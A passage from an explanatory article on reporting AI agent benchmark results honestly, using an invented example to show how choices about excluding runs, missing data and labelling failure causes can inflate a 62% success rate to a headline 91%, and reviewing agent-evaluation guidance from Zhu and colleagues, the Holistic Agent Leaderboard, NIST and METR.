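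The gap between the measures can be large. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run of the more elaborate framework. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five runs but only 15.5% all five times. (Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case. That figure is actually the largest gain from one run to the best of five, and the full gap for DeepSWE-preview alone is 37.4 points.)

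Raising the average success rate to the power k is a poor substitute for running each task k times. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs but succeeded in all eight runs on only about 25% of tasks. If every task had a 61% success rate and the runs were independent, it would have succeeded in all eight on about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o handled some tasks consistently and failed others most of the time.

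Five successes in five runs do not prove that a task is safe to hand over, either. By the same calculation that gave an upper bound for five failures, the true success rate could be as low as 55%. Excluding tasks also distorts both measures. Dropping the four tasks with no successes raises the share completed in all five runs from 30% to 37.5%, and the share completed at least once from 80% to 100%. Any agent would reach 100% on the second measure if the tasks it never completed were dropped.

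### Missing runs

If the engineer wants to know how the agent performs on working machines, the six runs that ended in infrastructure errors are missing data. The success rate is between 62%, if none of those runs would have succeeded, and 68%, if all of them would have. These bounds hold regardless of why the machines failed.

Dropping the six crashed runs gives a success rate of 62/94, or 66.0%. This assumes the six would have succeeded as often as the other 94, which means about four successes. But all six were on the 16 easier tasks, where 62 of the other 74 runs succeeded (83.8%). At that rate, about five of the six would have succeeded, and the estimate rises to 67%. Both estimates could be too high if the agent itself caused some of the crashes.

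Uncertainty from missing runs and sampling error can compound. The wide interval around 62% and the same kind of interval around 68% together span 45% to 81%, which is the range of success rates for similar tasks run on working machines.

Readers can calculate such bounds for any study that publishes how many runs it planned. Khanal and colleagues planned 23,760 runs and completed 23,392, so the missing 368 could change the overall rate by at most 1.5 points. But the study planned 2,376 runs for each of ten models, and if all the missing runs belonged to one model, they could change its rate by more than 15 points. Testers should therefore report the number of missing runs for each model.

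### Errors in the cause labels

The engineer separated the ten wrong answers from the eight suspected framework failures by reading logs, and people who read logs often disagree about causes. A simple check is to assume an error rate in this classification and recalculate the split.

Suppose one label in five is wrong, whether the true cause is the framework or the model. If the framework caused F of these 18 failures, we would expect 0.8F + 0.2(18 − F) to be labeled as framework failures. Setting this equal to the observed 8 gives F = 7.3, so errors in the two directions almost cancel out on average. With only 18 labels, chance could still shift the estimate by about three failures either way.

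Errors in one direction change the result more. The last column shows what happens to a rate that counts only successes and framework failures.

| Assumption about the labels | Framework failures | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| All are correct | 8 | 88.6% |
| One in five is wrong in both directions | 7.3 | 89.4% |
| The engineer called one in five framework failures a wrong answer | 10 | 86.1% |
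| The engineer called one in five wrong answers a framework failure | 5.5 | 91.9% |
| The framework also caused half of the 14 exhaustions | 15 | 80.5% |

The last row has the largest effect, although it changes none of the 18 labels. The engineer has not established why the 14 exhausted runs took so long. A developer who counts them as model failures is assuming the cause of more runs than the framework category contains.

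To replace the assumed error rate with an estimate, a second engineer could label a random sample of failures without seeing the first set of labels. Verma's study shows why the first labels should be hidden. The first check of its automatic classifier used 144 failures, but the author could see the classifier's label while choosing their own, which could easily have influenced the choice. A later check in the study was blind and used new cases.

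Giving each run one label can also hide a second fault. In Verma's data, the most common failure was output wrapped in formatting marks that the software could not read. Of 681 such outputs, 48.0% were valid after the marks were removed. The rest broke another rule, usually a limit on length. An engineer who blamed all 681 failures on formatting would expect removing the marks to fix about twice as many as it did.

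Agents often recover from errors, so an error in the log is not enough to establish why a task failed. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Excluding that share of failures from the invented example would remove about 15 of the 38 and raise the success rate to 73%. But on two of those benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained a failed tool call.

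### The choice of exclusion rule

Readers should be able to see how the rate changes under each defensible rule. The table applies each rule separately.

| Runs counted | Success rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| All scheduled runs | 62/100 (62.0%) | How often the agent finishes these tasks within 40 steps |
| All except infrastructure errors | 62/94 (66.0%) | The same on working machines, if the faults were unrelated to success |
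| Valid completions | 62/72 (86.1%) | How often a submitted answer is correct |
| The 16 tasks with at least one success | 62/80 (77.5%) | Past results on tasks selected by those results |
| Successes and suspected framework failures | 62/70 (88.6%) | Successes relative to failures blamed on the framework |

Only the first two rows can support a claim about how often the agent will finish a user's task. The third is useful alongside the 72% completion rate, the fourth needs new runs before anyone can apply it to future work, and the fifth depends on the cause labels.

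The engineer's 91.2% is missing because no consistent rule produces it: it counts only six of the eight suspected framework failures.

METR set a good example of this kind of disclosure in 2026, when it recalculated its time horizons under several reasonable analysis choices. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours with the usual method and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Other ways of relating success to task length reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR concluded that the results of reasonable choices generally stayed within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

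In the invented example, the choice of rule matters more than chance. The interval for similar tasks has an upper limit of 76%, and three of the five rates in the table are higher.

### Why a narrow interval can mislead

A developer could appear careful by publishing the 91.2% with a Wilson interval, which is 82% to 96% for 62 successes in 68 runs. This interval is narrower than the one for all 100 runs, despite using less data, because estimated rates vary less near 100%. It also lies entirely above the overall success rate of 62%.

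The formula uses only the number of successes and the number of runs, here 68, so the width of the interval does not reflect uncertainty about what would have happened in the missing runs, whether the labels are right, or whether another rule would have kept different runs. With ten times as many runs and the same exclusions, the interval would narrow to 89% to 93%, but all three uncertainties would remain.

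For this reason the engineer should report the sources of uncertainty separately. Combining them into one range would require a probability for each exclusion rule, and there is no good way to choose those probabilities.

### Existing guidance

Three recent efforts to improve agent testing address parts of this problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied the ideas of Kapoor and colleagues in 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The third is a draft guide, AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it in January 2026.

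The table compares their advice or practice. The NIST entries are based on the description in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

| | Checklist by Zhu and colleagues | Leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues | Draft by NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Measure and report the effect of known flaws | Names an excluded framework and gives the reason | Qualify claims, and consider publishing results for each task |
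| Limits | Manage limits on requests to outside services | Reports tokens and cost beside accuracy | Document the settings of the test |
| Errors | Detect service interruptions and stop the test; investigate easy tasks that agents always fail | Searches the logs for obstacles and bugs | Check for common bugs |

The checklist's advice to stop the test when a service fails keeps a tester from silently scoring an outage as the agent's failure, but the tester still needs a rule for the runs that the outage interrupted. The baselines it recommends are also needed because excluding runs deals only with failures, and some successes are false. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o, because many of the tasks were impossible by design and doing nothing counted as the right answer.

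In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. None met all the reporting criteria, and eight included no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The leaderboard is a useful example of disclosing gaps. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They evaluated a cheaper Claude model instead and disclosed the reason, so readers do not have to guess whether the missing result was bad.

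According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft distinguishes variation between repeated outputs from variation between possible test items. The first corresponds to the narrower interval in the invented example, and the second to the wider one. In related work, NIST tested a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate both kinds of variation together. NIST found, using data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

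The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and used five per task in their own study of 14 models. They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One fails on the same tasks each time, which a customer can learn to send elsewhere, and the other fails on different tasks each time. This is a good reason to publish the results for each task even when the average is precise.

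Guidance for testing agents is still less settled than guidance for testing plain language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does not cover agent tests and refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and the checklist. It was written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and Japan. Its general recommendations say that evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The same practice would work well for exclusions.

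A report should first give the success rate that counts every run, because most readers will remember the first number. Otherwise, a developer could follow every entry in the table and still put 91% in the headline, with the qualification further down.

### Rewriting a misleading sentence

If the developer's website listed the rate as "91% excluding model limitations", the arithmetic would be correct but the description would be wrong. The 32 excluded runs include six infrastructure errors and two suspected framework failures, so at most 24 could be model limitations. Nobody has tested whether the same model would have succeeded in those 24 runs, which are the exhaustions and wrong answers, with another framework or more steps.

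An accurate version could read:

"The agent succeeded in 62 of 100 scheduled runs (62%) on 20 tasks, with a limit of 40 steps. Excluding 32 failed runs, 26 of them under rules we chose after seeing the results, leaves 62 successes in 68 runs (91%). We have not tested whether the model or our framework caused the excluded failures."

If there is room for only one number, it should be 62%.
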